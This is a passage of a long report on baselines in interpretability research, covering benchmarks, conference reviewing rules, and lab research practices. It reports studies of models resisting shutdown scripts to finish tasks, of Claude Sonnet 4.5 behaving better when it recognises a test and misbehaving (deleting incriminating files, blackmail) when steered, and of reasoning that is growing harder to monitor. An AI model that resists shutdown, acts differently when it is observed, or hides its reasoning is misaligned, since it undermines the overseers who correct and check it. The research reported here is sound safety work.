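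Even this baseline could be stronger. The agent's limit of 25,000 tokens doesn't include what the tools return, and each call to one of the winning tools returns answers to a whole batch of prompts. The agent can therefore read far more of the model's answers than it could collect by chatting. Some of the 22-point gain may come from this extra sampling. Testing a chat tool that also sends prompts in batches would show how much.

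### Whose method wins

Benchmark builders often include a method of their own. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1 in the AxBench paper, and it was the only steering method that came near fine-tuning. They trained it simultaneously to detect a concept and to steer towards it, the two abilities AxBench measures. In MIB, the best methods in both tracks came from earlier papers by members of the team. Karvonen and Nanda, who worked on SAEBench, also helped invent Matryoshka SAEs.

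None of this is evidence of cheating. Experts in a subject are the most likely to build both good methods and good benchmarks, and Wu and colleagues reported plainly that prompting beat their method. The supervised directions in MIB had an obvious advantage because they were the only features learned with supervision, and the MIB team treats them as an upper reference. But people who believe in an idea tend to build it into both their methods and their tests. Chanin later advised against using two of the five measures on which Matryoshka SAEs did best.

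MIB has the best safeguard of the four. Its organisers keep part of the test data private and run other people's submissions on it, so an outsider can take first place and nobody can tune a method on the final test questions.

### How the scores go wrong

A benchmark's default settings can determine which method scores best, and few users change them. One SAEBench measure deletes the latents most closely tied to an unwanted pattern, such as gender in the biographies that SHIFT was tested on. Chanin compared its scores with the true quality of SAEs trained on artificial data. Better SAEs tended to score higher when the test deleted ten latents (correlation 0.65) but lower when it deleted 500 (correlation −0.64), so a default of 500 would have rewarded worse SAEs until another researcher checked the measure.

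The tuning of the baselines also becomes fixed. Mueller and colleagues say that they did not search exhaustively for the best settings for their second track's baselines and that all its tasks probably have room for improvement. A method that beats one of those scores may be better, or may only have been tuned more. Because the comparison is public, others can improve the baselines, but someone still has to do that tuning.

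Once a score becomes a target, authors can also improve it without improving anything else. This objection applies to all task-driven research, but here noise makes such gains easy. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, differing in a single setting, three times each. On many measures, a different variant won in each of the three rounds. Only seven of the 34 scores he examined reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. A team that trains a few variants once each and picks the best will usually have an improvement to report, but it will often be due to luck.

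Private test data wouldn't prevent this, because the problem is the measure, not the particular questions. More data does help. SAEBench's maintainers added its most reliable measure, the probing test with 113 tasks, after publication, which is a good reason to treat a benchmark as software that needs maintenance.

### Ageing baselines and planted answers

Some baselines become outdated faster than others. In AxBench, moving from the 2B model to the 9B model raised the prompting score by half but did not improve the difference-in-means score. If this trend continues in larger models, the published prompting scores will increasingly understate how well prompting works on current models. A new steering method that beats AxBench's prompting score of 1.07 on a Gemma model from 2024 would still have to beat prompting on a model that people use today.

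Several of these benchmarks also depend on answers that the organisers planted, and the planting method affects the results. In Sheshadri and colleagues' study, tools that read or change activations raised the auditor's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The same tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. If the team had planted behaviours only through documents, they might have concluded that looking inside a model helps an auditor.

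They rightly planned for this by varying the training, but nobody knows which version is closer to a model that became deceptive by itself, and perhaps neither is close. The same doubt applies to Chanin's artificial data. When he made reasonable changes to how he generated the data, the correlation between true quality and the measure that deletes unwanted patterns ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. This is a good reason to distrust the measure, but it also means that a measure could pass on one artificial dataset and fail on another.

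### Do later papers reuse the baselines?

The best evidence of reuse is a contest at an interpretability workshop that used MIB as its test, reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). Combining several methods worked particularly well for finding circuits, and non-linear features brought substantial improvements in the other track. Mueller and colleagues had guessed that one task on which every baseline did badly might need non-linear features. The contest came about seven months after MIB appeared, so a paper that now compares its method only with MIB's original baselines is already out of date.

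Every entry in a contest like this goes through the same evaluation, so nobody can leave out a baseline. Authors of ordinary papers can choose which baselines to run. Jørgensen and Hansen, for example, reran two of AxBench's comparisons, prompting and the SAE with Neuronpedia descriptions, and copied the scores for the rest. Nobody seems to have counted how many papers on steering or SAEs run the supplied baselines on their own tasks, how many copy the scores, and how many ignore the benchmarks. One could start by checking whether papers that cite AxBench report results for prompting and difference in means on the same concepts as their new method.

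Search research is a discouraging precedent. It had shared test collections and published scores, but weak baselines persisted, and nobody required authors to include better ones.

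## What do reviewers, conferences and funders require?

A conference can reject a paper for leaving out an obvious baseline, but the big conferences rarely state this as a rule. They ask reviewers to check that the evidence supports the claims. Much of their specific advice about comparisons is meant to stop reviewers from demanding too many.

Interpretability researchers who want peer review mostly submit to a few venues. NeurIPS (formerly NIPS), ICML and ICLR are large, general machine learning conferences. ACL Rolling Review (ARR) runs peer review for the main natural language processing conferences. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) is a journal.

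### Where the guidelines mention baselines

For 2026, NeurIPS asks authors to assign their paper to one of five contribution types, and reviewers interpret the same criteria differently for each. Its clearest demand for baselines applies only to "use-inspired" papers, which meet an existing need outside the conference's own community. These papers should compare a new method with both commonly used approaches that don't involve machine learning and baseline machine-learning methods. NeurIPS expects most submissions to be "general" papers. For these, it tells reviewers to check that the claims are well supported and to ask whether the work handles a difficult task better than earlier work, but it doesn't mention baselines.

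A team with a new detector for harmful requests could plausibly submit its paper as either use-inspired or general. A reviewer who wanted a comparison with a keyword filter could cite the guidelines if the paper was use-inspired, but would have to argue that the paper's claims depend on that comparison if it was general.

NeurIPS is more direct with its area chairs, who oversee each paper's reviews and help decide whether to accept it. Before the authors reply to the reviews, the area chair lists the most important problems. NeurIPS's examples are an error that undermines the main theorem and "a critical baseline that is missing". NeurIPS also tells area chairs to steer authors away from unreasonable requests for more experiments. So a missing baseline can get a paper rejected, provided that someone notices it and the area chair considers it critical.

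ICML asks whether the experiments are well designed, but its instructions for ordinary papers don't mention baselines. ICLR doesn't mention them either, but it reprints a real review as a model of how to recommend rejection. The paper under review proposed a new reinforcement learning method. The reviewer suspected that an older method had lost on two small tasks only because its default settings were made for other games and nobody had tuned it for these tasks. The reviewer also objected that every method had used the same step size, which might suit the new method best. These objections amount to a demand for tuning parity, which identical settings don't provide. But the review is only an example, and ICLR has no rule that authors must report how they tuned their baselines.

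A conference could make the check routine by putting it on the review form. The 2026 form for AISTATS, a conference on statistics and AI, nearly does this by including "appropriate baselines/statistics" in an example under the top answer for significance. In 2023, ACL, the main language-processing conference, told reviewers to check the baseline whenever a paper's strengths included performance. Even with such instructions, reviewers may disagree about which baselines are appropriate, as they did in the 2018 review of NIPS papers.

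### Recent work and preprints

Conferences also don't require authors to compare with very recent papers, because there is too little time to rerun a method that came out the week before the deadline.

| Venue | Too recent to require | Preprints without peer review |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Online after March 1, 2026 | Treated like published papers |
| ICLR 2026 | Published on or after July 24, 2025, two months before the deadline | Never required |
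| ARR | Published less than three months before the deadline | Not required |

NeurIPS expects authors to discuss very recent work and compare with it where feasible, but won't reject a paper because of the comparison. ICLR encourages authors to cite recent papers and preprints they know about, but says a paper can't be rejected for leaving out a comparison with recent work.

How reviewers treat unreviewed work matters a great deal in interpretability. Barez and colleagues use two colours for citations in their survey's overview of methods, to separate formally published work from work without peer review. Smith and colleagues' comparison on harmful requests and the test in which deleting gendered words did about as well as SHIFT both came out as blog posts. An ICLR reviewer couldn't reject a paper merely for ignoring either post, but could still ask for a linear probe, which is far older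 than the posts. Deleting the gendered words, however, is specific to that dataset, and authors who had missed the post might never think of it.

### Novelty and negative results

NeurIPS and ICML say, in almost the same words, that originality doesn't require a new method and that insight from evaluating existing methods is equally valuable. ICLR says that failing to reach the state of the art (the best results so far) isn't in itself a reason to reject a paper. In principle, then, a study that finds a simple method works as well as a complicated one should do fine at all three.

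However, these venues also weigh how much a paper matters. ICML reviewers rate soundness, presentation, significance and originality separately, from 1 to 4, and ICML reminds them that a paper can be sound even if its contribution is modest. They also give one overall score from 1 to 6. An "accept" (5) is for a solid paper with high impact on at least one area of AI, or moderate-to-high impact on several. In the earlier invented example, a team's gain fell from 8 points to 3 when it split its time between its own method and the baseline. The better baseline makes the paper sounder but also makes the result look less significant, and the overall score has to reflect both.

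NeurIPS added a paper type for negative results in 2026, with a deliberately high bar. Authors have to support the result with deeper analysis than a report that an experiment failed, and the result has to contradict something that people widely believe. They don't need to offer a solution. NeurIPS gives an example of a paper that would fall short, which shows that a linear classifier can't separate classes divided by a curved boundary. This is provable and important, but readers either know it already or won't be surprised.

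NeurIPS (2026) also lists published papers that would have suited the new type. One is a 2016 paper by Zhang and colleagues on why neural networks do well on data they haven't seen. Researchers at the time thought the explanation was much the same as for older models, and the paper argued convincingly that it couldn't be.

Many simple-baseline papers would struggle to meet this standard. The finding that a linear probe beat SAEs at detecting harmful requests was surprising in early 2025. After several such results, a team that found the same on a new task would have trouble calling it unexpected, even though anyone working on that task would want to know. Teams often can't fully explain the result either. Smith and colleagues traced part of the SAEs' worse performance to poor reconstruction but couldn't separate the remaining causes.

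Such a paper would probably do better as a general submission, or in NeurIPS's separate track for evaluations and datasets. NeurIPS gives an example for that track: a health AI study that reports negative results but is mainly about how to evaluate the systems.

### TMLR asks only whether the claims hold

TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* require reviewers to judge whether accurate and convincing evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in its findings. If a paper meets both criteria, TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* call for acceptance even if the contribution is modest.

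Authors whose evidence falls short of their claims can run more experiments or claim less. TMLR has reviewers say whether each change they request, such as adding a baseline, is critical for acceptance or would only strengthen the paper.

The hypothetical detector from earlier scored 93%, against 94% for a tuned linear probe and 85% for a control with random features. If the paper claimed that SAEs improve the detection of harmful requests, a TMLR reviewer should require a comparison with the tuned probe, and the claim would fail. But the paper could instead claim that SAE features carry information about harm that random features lack. The control supports that claim well enough that TMLR could accept the paper without a probe.

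This test removes much of the reason for running a weak baseline, because authors can publish a gain of 2 points as easily as a gain of 8. But readers may still not get the comparison they need. Someone choosing a detector would learn from the more modest paper that SAE features carry some information about harm, but not that a probe works as well.

### Lazy objections

ACL Rolling Review takes the most care to warn reviewers against bad reasons for rejecting a paper. Its guidelines list objections, several of them about baselines, that reviewers often make without much thought, a habit that natural language processing researchers call "lazy thinking". These objections may point to a real problem, but reviewers are supposed to check before treating them as weaknesses.

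| Objection | ARR's answer |
|---|---|
| The results don't beat the state of the art | This matters only if the authors claim that they do |
| The results are negative | People need to know when something fails where it could be expected to work |
| The method is too simple | Simple solutions are preferable because they are less brittle and easier to deploy |
| The authors could also run experiment X | This is a reason to reject only if a claim depends on it |
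| The authors should compare with a closed model | This is reasonable only if it bears directly on a claim |

(A closed model is one whose developer doesn't release it, such as those behind ChatGPT.)

The first three answers help anyone who wants to publish a simple method or a failed replication. The last two limit what reviewers can demand, including baselines. Reviewers can still ask for important comparisons, but they have to explain why the paper's claims need them. ARR also asks reviewers to name the methods they mean instead of writing that a paper lacks recent baselines. For the invented detector, a reviewer could properly ask for a comparison with a tuned linear probe on the same activations, because the authors claim that the SAE improves detection. The authors would know what to run, and an area chair who hadn't studied the paper could tell whether the request was fair.

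*LazyReview* (2025), a collection of sentences from reviews sorted by the kind of lazy thinking they show, gives some idea of how common these objections are. The most frequent kind was asking for an extra experiment. Missing comparisons have a separate label, so this doesn't show that most requests for baselines are lazy, but it does suggest why ARR wrote the rule.

Since October 2024, authors have been able to report reviews that break ARR's guidelines. The area chair judges whether the report has merit and takes it into account. This gives authors some protection against reviewers who demand too much, but it doesn't help catch reviewers who miss an untuned baseline, because authors have no reason to report them.

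### How a demand for baselines goes wrong

Reviewers sometimes ask for irrelevant comparisons. A paper that explains how a model plans a rhyme doesn't have to show that its method steers the model better than a prompt, because it makes no claim about steering. Comparisons with closed models are often unhelpful too. ARR points out that little is known about these models and that their training data may include the test questions.

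A closed model can still be the right baseline. When Kempf and colleagues compared ways of finding differences between two chatbots, they tested an SAE against a language model that read the chatbots' replies. A company looking for such differences could use any language model it could afford, so a paper claiming that SAEs are the best tool for this should compare them with a good language model, closed or not.

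Other requests need too much compute. NeurIPS reminds reviewers that authors may not have the computers to run large experiments at short notice, and asks them to explain what question a new experiment would answer. A student can't run anything as large as Lucic and colleagues' retuning of seven image generators in reply to a review. If a claim depends on an experiment the authors can't run, the sensible solution is to claim less, as TMLR allows. Lack of compute doesn't justify leaving out a linear probe or a difference in means, which need very little.

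Timing is a harder problem, because reviewers usually ask for a baseline months after the authors could most easily have run it. ICLR lets authors revise the paper during the discussion with reviewers, and in 2027 it allows a tenth page at that stage to make room for new results, though new experiments should still be limited in scope. NeurIPS doesn't allow revisions during the discussion. Authors can describe new results in a reply of up to 10,000 characters per review, but the decision is still based on the original submission.

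These NeurIPS instructions are hard to reconcile. An area chair may name a missing baseline as the main obstacle to acceptance, and should be ready to accept the paper if the authors address it. Yet the authors' reply is only supposed to clarify what they already submitted. Authors who run the baseline in time for the reply can't be sure how much credit they will get, though NeurIPS expects them to update the final version if the paper is accepted.

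A baseline added during review is also likely to be weak, because the authors have only a few days to run an unfamiliar method and a strong interest in it doing worse than their own. A reviewer who has to request a baseline this late should at least ask how many settings the authors tried for each method.

At ARR, authors can revise a paper and resubmit it in a later round. Reviewers of the new version aren't supposed to raise problems that nobody mentioned the first time, unless these are critical to the paper's soundness. This rule is fair to authors, but if the first reviewers overlooked a missing baseline, it may never come up unless a later reviewer can argue that it is critical. gucci-j (2025), a researcher who has been through the process, reports that some reviewers raise new problems anyway and give low scores even to papers substantially revised in response to the earlier reviews.

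### Where corrections can appear

Researchers who find that a published gain disappears against a stronger baseline can send the result to several venues, most of them outside the main conference programmes. One is "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop for negative results, which met at ICLR in 2026 and focused on where language models need to improve. The criteria in the ICLR workshop's *Reviewer guidelines* include clear writing and a reasonable argument that fits the theme.

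The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge invites researchers to repeat published work, and is still running, according to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announcement. TMLR gives reproducibility certificates to reproductions that go beyond verification by adding analyses or experiments that provide new insight. It gave 22 in 2024, up from 8 in 2023, but these numbers are tiny for a field in which a single submission deadline in language processing can attract thousands of papers.

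In 2025, researchers proposed that machine-learning conferences create a separate track for refutations and critiques of earlier papers. NeurIPS's 2026 guide to where authors should submit doesn't include such a track. The new negative-results type would suit some of these papers, but NeurIPS tells reviewers that a negative result about something few people want isn't significant. A careful refutation of one moderately popular paper might well fail that test, even though it would clearly belong in a refutations track.

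A correction published in any of these outlets may not reach readers of the original paper, because it appears separately, often under a different title and by people they have never heard of.

### A proposal for reviewing that never stops

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, ACL, July 2026) proposes keeping corrections together with the original claims. Its main example concerns small networks that had learned group operations, which are rules for combining two items into a third, much as adding hours on a clock gives another hour. Two peer-reviewed papers, one from 2023 and one from 2024, gave conflicting accounts of how the networks do this. In 2025, a third paper showed that each account was partly right, but that differences in method had made the two impossible to compare directly.

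They propose a public platform where researchers can post experiments too small for a paper, such as replications, failed attempts and single objections, and attach them to the claims they affect. Anyone could comment or continue the work at any time. If many discussions led to the same advice, users would turn it into a guideline with its own page of evidence for and against. For example, someone might propose that every study of a certain kind should include a particular test, and others could cite an experiment in which that test gave the wrong answer.

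The platform would also record what each claim depends on. If a finding relied on an assumption that later turned out to be false, software would mark the finding as doubtful and alert the people following it. AI agents would help trace these dependencies and rerun code, and people would check the agents' work. To encourage contributions, the platform would let users build a public record of their reviews and replications, much as programmers do with code.

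The proposed platform could help with simple baselines. The test of deleting gendered words was too small for a conference paper, but anyone thinking of using SHIFT should see it, and the platform would show it beside the original result. Marks found the test and responded to it through existing forums, so corrections can already reach the people involved, but someone who reads the original paper two years later is less likely to find them.

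Lan and colleagues suggest example guidelines that are mostly about controls and robustness. They recommend testing a method on random models or scrambled labels, reporting unfavourable cases, and following up a probe by intervening on the model. Their main examples don't include a comparison with a simpler method. An auditor who followed only these guidelines could approve the invented SAE detector because it beats its random control, without asking for a tuned linear probe. A guideline on simple baselines would be easy to add, and Lan and colleagues expect users to add more guidelines.

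It is less certain that anyone would do the work. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet recruited the active users the platform needs. Researchers gain little today from checking small parts of other people's papers, and a public profile may not be enough to change that. Lan and colleagues' main example also isn't strong evidence for a new system, because the ordinary system resolved the conflict with a third paper about two years after the first.

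They also consider the objection that formal standards would stifle creativity. They reply that the guidelines should be minimal, open to revision, and one part of judging a study's quality. They warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

### What a funder can do earlier

Funders can ask about baselines before anyone has run an experiment, when a comparison is easiest to plan and nobody has a result to protect. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project and Schmidt Sciences all support technical safety research, so they could do this. Applicants could state the simplest method that might solve the same problem, how long they will spend tuning it, and what result would make them stop.

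Unlike reviewers, funders can also pay for the baselines they demand. At the earlier estimate of $4,200 for people to implement one competing method, three baselines would cost $12,600, or about 6% of a hypothetical $200,000 grant. AI agents might do the work for much less.

The plan will need updating during a long project because prompting baselines become outdated as models improve. If a funder held the team to the original comparison, the baseline would look more rigorous than it was.

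### Do the rules change anything?

The evidence on how to improve reviews is better than the evidence on whether rules about baselines lead authors to run better baselines. *LazyReview* reports a controlled experiment in which reviews revised after feedback on lazy thinking were more comprehensive and actionable than reviews written without it. The feedback was about the reviewer's own text, which may well work better than a long list in a guide.

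Written advice alone seems to have had limited success. In 2021, ACL's *Reviewing Advice* said that some reviewers at earlier conferences had given low scores to any system that fell short of the state of the art, and told reviewers not to reject papers for this. ARR still lists this objection among common reviewing mistakes. Reviewers may raise it less often now, but evidently often enough that ARR thinks they need the reminder.

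ARR requires authors to complete a checklist on responsible research, but reports that some treat it as a formality and answer "yes" to everything, including questions that don't apply to their work. Since December 2024, it has been able to reject the worst cases without review. NeurIPS also requires a checklist, but tells reviewers that answering "no" to some questions usually isn't a reason for rejection. This makes it easier to answer honestly, but it also means that a "no" may have no consequences.

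Reiter (2026), in *Please follow the rules for ARR/ACL papers*, wishes reviewers would reject papers that break the rules. Reiter mostly complains about presentation, such as diagram text too small to read. This is one person's view, but if reviewers let through such visible problems, they are unlikely to catch a hidden one like a badly tuned baseline.

Reviewers also have less and less time to look. ACL Rolling Review (2026) describes a reviewing crisis in which submissions are growing far faster than the number of reviewers. It received about 17,000 papers in May 2026, 38% of them from authors with no publication record that it could find, and brought in a new policy in October to make reviewing sustainable. It would be unrealistic to ask every reviewer to investigate how each method was tuned, but if authors were asked to state how many settings they tried for each method, a reviewer could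 check this in seconds.

Conferences could test whether requiring authors to report their tuning leads to stronger baselines. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its reviewing, and in 2026 it planned one on reviewers' use of language models. NeurIPS could introduce the requirement in randomly chosen subject areas, then have independent researchers rerun a sample of baselines from those areas and from the others. If the requirement worked, published baselines in the areas that had it should be closer to the best scores the independent researchers could get.

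## What do laboratory teams and mentors tell researchers to try first?

When a reviewer asks for a baseline, researchers have often already spent months on their new method. A team can avoid this by trying simple methods first. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a process based on that rule.

### Google DeepMind's process

The team starts from a goal that would help make very capable AI safe, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they recognise a test. It calls this goal the North Star. Nobody can experiment on future models, so the team next picks a proxy task, which is a measurable task on today's models where success would be evidence of progress towards the goal. In this example, it might take a current model that behaves well because it has noticed a test, and try to suppress its awareness of the test.

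A proxy task is good if succeeding at it would convince the researchers that they were closer to their goal. Lowering an SAE's reconstruction error fails this test, because the team couldn't say what a lower error would allow anyone to do. Even a good proxy can become misleading when people optimise for it. A lie detector that only catches models writing "I should lie now" could get a top score on a benchmark of such cases but miss a model that deceives strategically.

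The next step is method minimalism. The researchers try everything that might work, starting with the simplest methods: prompting, steering, linear probes, reading the model's written reasoning (chain of thought), and writing the first words of its answer for it. If these all fall short, they investigate why, build something better and compare it with the simpler methods. They will use a complicated method if it performs better. But Google DeepMind admits that its researchers are drawn to fancy techniques, and warns that each added layer of complexity brings another setting to tune and more places for bugs.

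A rough calculation supports this order. Suppose the simple methods take c days to try and solve the problem with probability p, while a new method takes C days. Trying the simple ones first takes c + (1 − p)C days on average, so it saves time whenever

p > c / C

If, for illustration, the simple methods take 3 days to try and the new one takes 60, trying the simple methods first saves time on average as long as they have more than a 5% chance of working. The true threshold is lower, because a paper on the new method would need their scores as baselines anyway.

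Some of the team's projects keep one proxy task from start to finish. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang did one under the team's supervision at MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. They wanted to control what a model learns when all its training data contains a misleading cue, and their proxy task was to stop a model from learning such a cue without changing the data. Several ideas failed before they found they could remove the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations. The rule against changing the data excludes the most obvious baseline, collecting better data, so the result matters for cases where nobody can do that, like Marks's X-rays from two hospitals.

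For other projects, which start from curiosity, the team recommends picking a setting where useful discoveries seem likely, exploring freely for a fixed period, and then looking for an objective test of the findings. It aims for two weeks and advises against extending the period more than once. The test shouldn't depend on interpretability's own concepts. For example, showing that an SAE latent labelled "test awareness" affects a model is weak evidence, and showing that a vector made from prompts about testing makes the model blackmail people more often is better evidence.

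A middle course is to adopt a tentative task and change it after a few days. DeepMind's researchers did this while reading transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro. They found some awareness of being tested and what looked like frustration ("My trust in reality is fading"). They say the work was much less productive before they had a goal in mind.

### Why Gemini disabled the shutdown script

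The team's main example of stopping at a simple method is its study of Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to shutdown, described in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* Palisade Research had first reported the behaviour in several models, most often OpenAI's o3. In DeepMind's version of the test, the model ran a command to get each maths problem and had to submit all its answers at the end. On the third call, the model received a warning that the next call would shut it down, preventing it from submitting anything.

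Examining the internals of a model this large takes a lot of resources, so the researchers read its reasoning instead. Whenever the model failed to comply after an advance warning, it had written that it needed to finish its task or at least save its progress. The researchers then tested this explanation by changing the instructions and running each version 1,000 times.

| Version | Complied immediately |
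|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown message may appear and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

If the model were trying to survive, it should have resisted most when it faced being wiped, but it never resisted in that case. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions.

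The 7% makes the original behaviour look worse than it was. The researchers counted anything other than an immediate call as a failure, including an attempt to save the answers, while Palisade counted only successful sabotage. The rise from 84% to 100% also followed two changes. The researchers gave shutdown precedence, and they told the model to keep making the call because it sometimes did nothing, believing this was how to accept a shutdown. So some of the 16% may have been failed attempts to obey. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%.

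Palisade's clearer instructions reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it, and Google DeepMind confirmed that its own wording worked better. Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex programming models occasionally resisted even with Google DeepMind's wording. Google DeepMind guesses that these models treat the script as another coding puzzle, but it can't check because the models are closed. Google DeepMind's earlier explanation of the resistance is therefore well supported only for the three models it tested.

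A commenter on the study suggested another reading, in which the model realizes staying on helps it finish its task but gives explicit instructions more weight. It might therefore resist shutdown in other situations where nobody had thought to forbid it. A member of the team replied that this reasoning is tied to the assigned task and isn't evidence of a general drive to survive. Under either reading, the model would comply fully once the instructions were clear, so the prompt experiment can't show which is right.

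### Making a model less aware of a test

The method used on Sonnet 4.5 was simple, but the evidence is less clear than short accounts suggest. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the report published with the model, describes tests that put it in invented situations where it might be tempted to misbehave, for example by deleting incriminating files while nobody is logging. The model misbehaved in none of the 100 situations, but in more than 80 it said the situation looked like a test.

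The researchers tried steering the model away from 14 directions that might represent this awareness. Ten were SAE latents, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four each came from a pair of prompts. For one pair, the researchers subtracted the activations at the end of "The following is a real scenario" from those at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario". This is a difference in means with one example on each side.

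Steering away from any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Misbehaviour rose to 8 or 9% with the most effective directions, but most produced between 1 and 5% or none. As a control, the researchers steered with ten random SAE latents, which reduced mentions of tests by less and produced no misbehaviour. The effect varied a lot between tests.

| Test | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Misbehaved, unsteered | Misbehaved, steered | Older model (Sonnet 4) |
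|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations, 100 prompts | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Sabotaging research, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

The 8% is therefore the highest result on one test, not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use. Anthropic concludes that the model behaved well partly because it was aware of being tested, but that it had also improved in ways unrelated to that awareness. In one example, the steered model deleted the incriminating files without discussing whether it should, and the researchers note that steering may simply have made it reason less well.

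Google DeepMind counts this as a win for simple prompts over SAEs, but the comparison was hardly fair. The researchers gave every SAE direction the same length but let the lengths of the prompt-pair directions vary, so some prompt-pair directions may have steered the model more strongly. They chose the steering strengths informally, aiming for the largest visible effect that didn't garble the text. The random latents matched the SAE directions in length, so they are a weaker control for the prompt pairs. In a separate set of longer simulated conversations, one SAE latent and one prompt pair stood out for increasing several kinds of bad behaviour.

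Still, two short sentences did at least as well as a method that takes far more work, which is reason enough to try them first. The SAEs also made it possible to search for latents that had become more active on these tests during training, which is how four of the latents were found. A prompt pair can reveal such a change only if someone guesses the concept first.

The simple method may not carry over to newer models. *Tim Hua's Shortform* discusses Anthropic's similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.5, in which steering again reduced the model's remarks about testing but hardly changed misbehaviour. Hua, who had worked on a similar project at MATS, guesses that changes in training made the model rely less on noticing a test as a reminder to behave well. The steering may also have suppressed the model's remarks more than its awareness of being tested.

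### Curiosity first, task later

Jack Lindsey's team, which did the Sonnet 4.5 work, uses a different process from Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind asked Lindsey to compare the two approaches and reports that the team picks an interesting question, then tries latents, probes, steering and anything else until it understands what is going on. The team uses objective tasks as a final check. Lindsey finds these tasks less helpful during the research and is wary of relying on them too much.

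The test-awareness work began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The model blackmailed people more, which was a sign that they had found something. But blackmail would have been a bad target, because maximising it could easily have produced a vector that made the model behave worse without affecting its awareness of being tested. Counting the model's remarks about testing wasn't enough either, since several vectors eliminated the remarks without producing any blackmail.

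Another project, led by Christina Lu at MATS, began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. The team explored for a month or two without a clear goal, then noticed that the main direction of variation in its data seemed to track how much the model was behaving like that character. It found objective tasks only after that, such as checking whether holding the model at the assistant end of this direction made it harder to jailbreak. DeepMind's researchers concede that the project might have failed if it had started with a proxy task, and their own two-week limit might have ended it early.

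They think Lindsey's team can work this way because it has excellent judgement and is among the first to study the internals of new models, where discoveries are easier to make. Most researchers have neither advantage. The disagreement is only about when to choose a task, since Lindsey's team also uses very simple methods while exploring freely. Lu's team made its main discovery with principal component analysis, one of the oldest tools in statistics, and the Sonnet 4.5 work relied partly on pairs of sentences.

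### Why the cheapest methods may get worse

A year after DeepMind's post, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change of direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities are catching misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention in its output, tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, and doing basic research on how models think and generalise.

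However, Lindsey expects black-box methods, which use only a model's output and written reasoning, to become less reliable because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Nanda told Wiblin in a 2025 interview that reading a model's thoughts was convenient but "very fragile". Researchers could lose explanations like the one in the shutdown study, which came from what Gemini wrote.

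There are also more incidents to investigate, since AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. To explain one, investigators often need to know what the model was thinking when it acted, which its written reasoning may not show.

Trying simple methods first is still reasonable, because a simple method can look inside the model. Linear probes do this, and Shone and Dunlap did it with individual neurons. But baselines that read a model's reasoning may get weaker as models improve, so a monitor that caught nearly everything on a 2025 model could be a poor baseline for a 2027 one. This is another reason to keep rerunning baselines.

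There is already some evidence that a more elaborate method can help here. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One describes a list of activations in ordinary language, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. AI agents that could read the descriptions also beat the baselines on an auditing benchmark.

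The method is expensive, since it requires training two language models, but method minimalism allows for that when cheaper methods fail.

### What mentors teach

Nanda gives newcomers much the same advice as the DeepMind post. His guide, *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), recommends spending no more than a month on the basics, then doing practice projects of one to five days, and then full projects in sprints of one or two weeks. It advises reviewing each sprint and moving to another project unless the current one is going very well. The guide also tells readers to look at their data, do the simple things that work, use real baselines and show that they haven't cherry-picked their examples.

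Ethan Perez, who supervises alignment research at Anthropic, puts more weight on speed. His *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024) covers language model experiments outside interpretability. He most values collaborators who get ideas to work quickly, ideally discussing an idea one day and reporting the next day whether it worked. Hardly anyone can train and test a new kind of SAE overnight, so this pace favours simple methods. It doesn't guarantee strong baselines, though, because a fast researcher can still run 50 experiments on a new method and only one on the method it is compared with.

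Similar advice predates the argument over SAEs. In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), Andrej Karpathy told engineers to study their data, get a very simple model working from start to finish, and add complexity one piece at a time. As a routine way to catch bugs, he also suggested a control condition in which the model is trained with its inputs blanked out, to check that it does better with the real inputs.

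All of these mentors want an early result that takes little work, but they differ on where the task comes from. Karpathy's engineers already have one, DeepMind's team derives one from a safety goal, and Lindsey's team may not have one for months. Perez and Nanda both push for speed, but Nanda asks more explicitly for baselines in his guide. A student who followed only the advice about speed could still write a paper with a weak comparison.

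### Evidence that the advice works

Most of the evidence is anecdotal. Google DeepMind says its confidence comes from many projects, and that it chose the Sonnet 4.5 case because the case illustrates the lessons unusually clearly. A case chosen for its clarity can't show how often the process succeeds.

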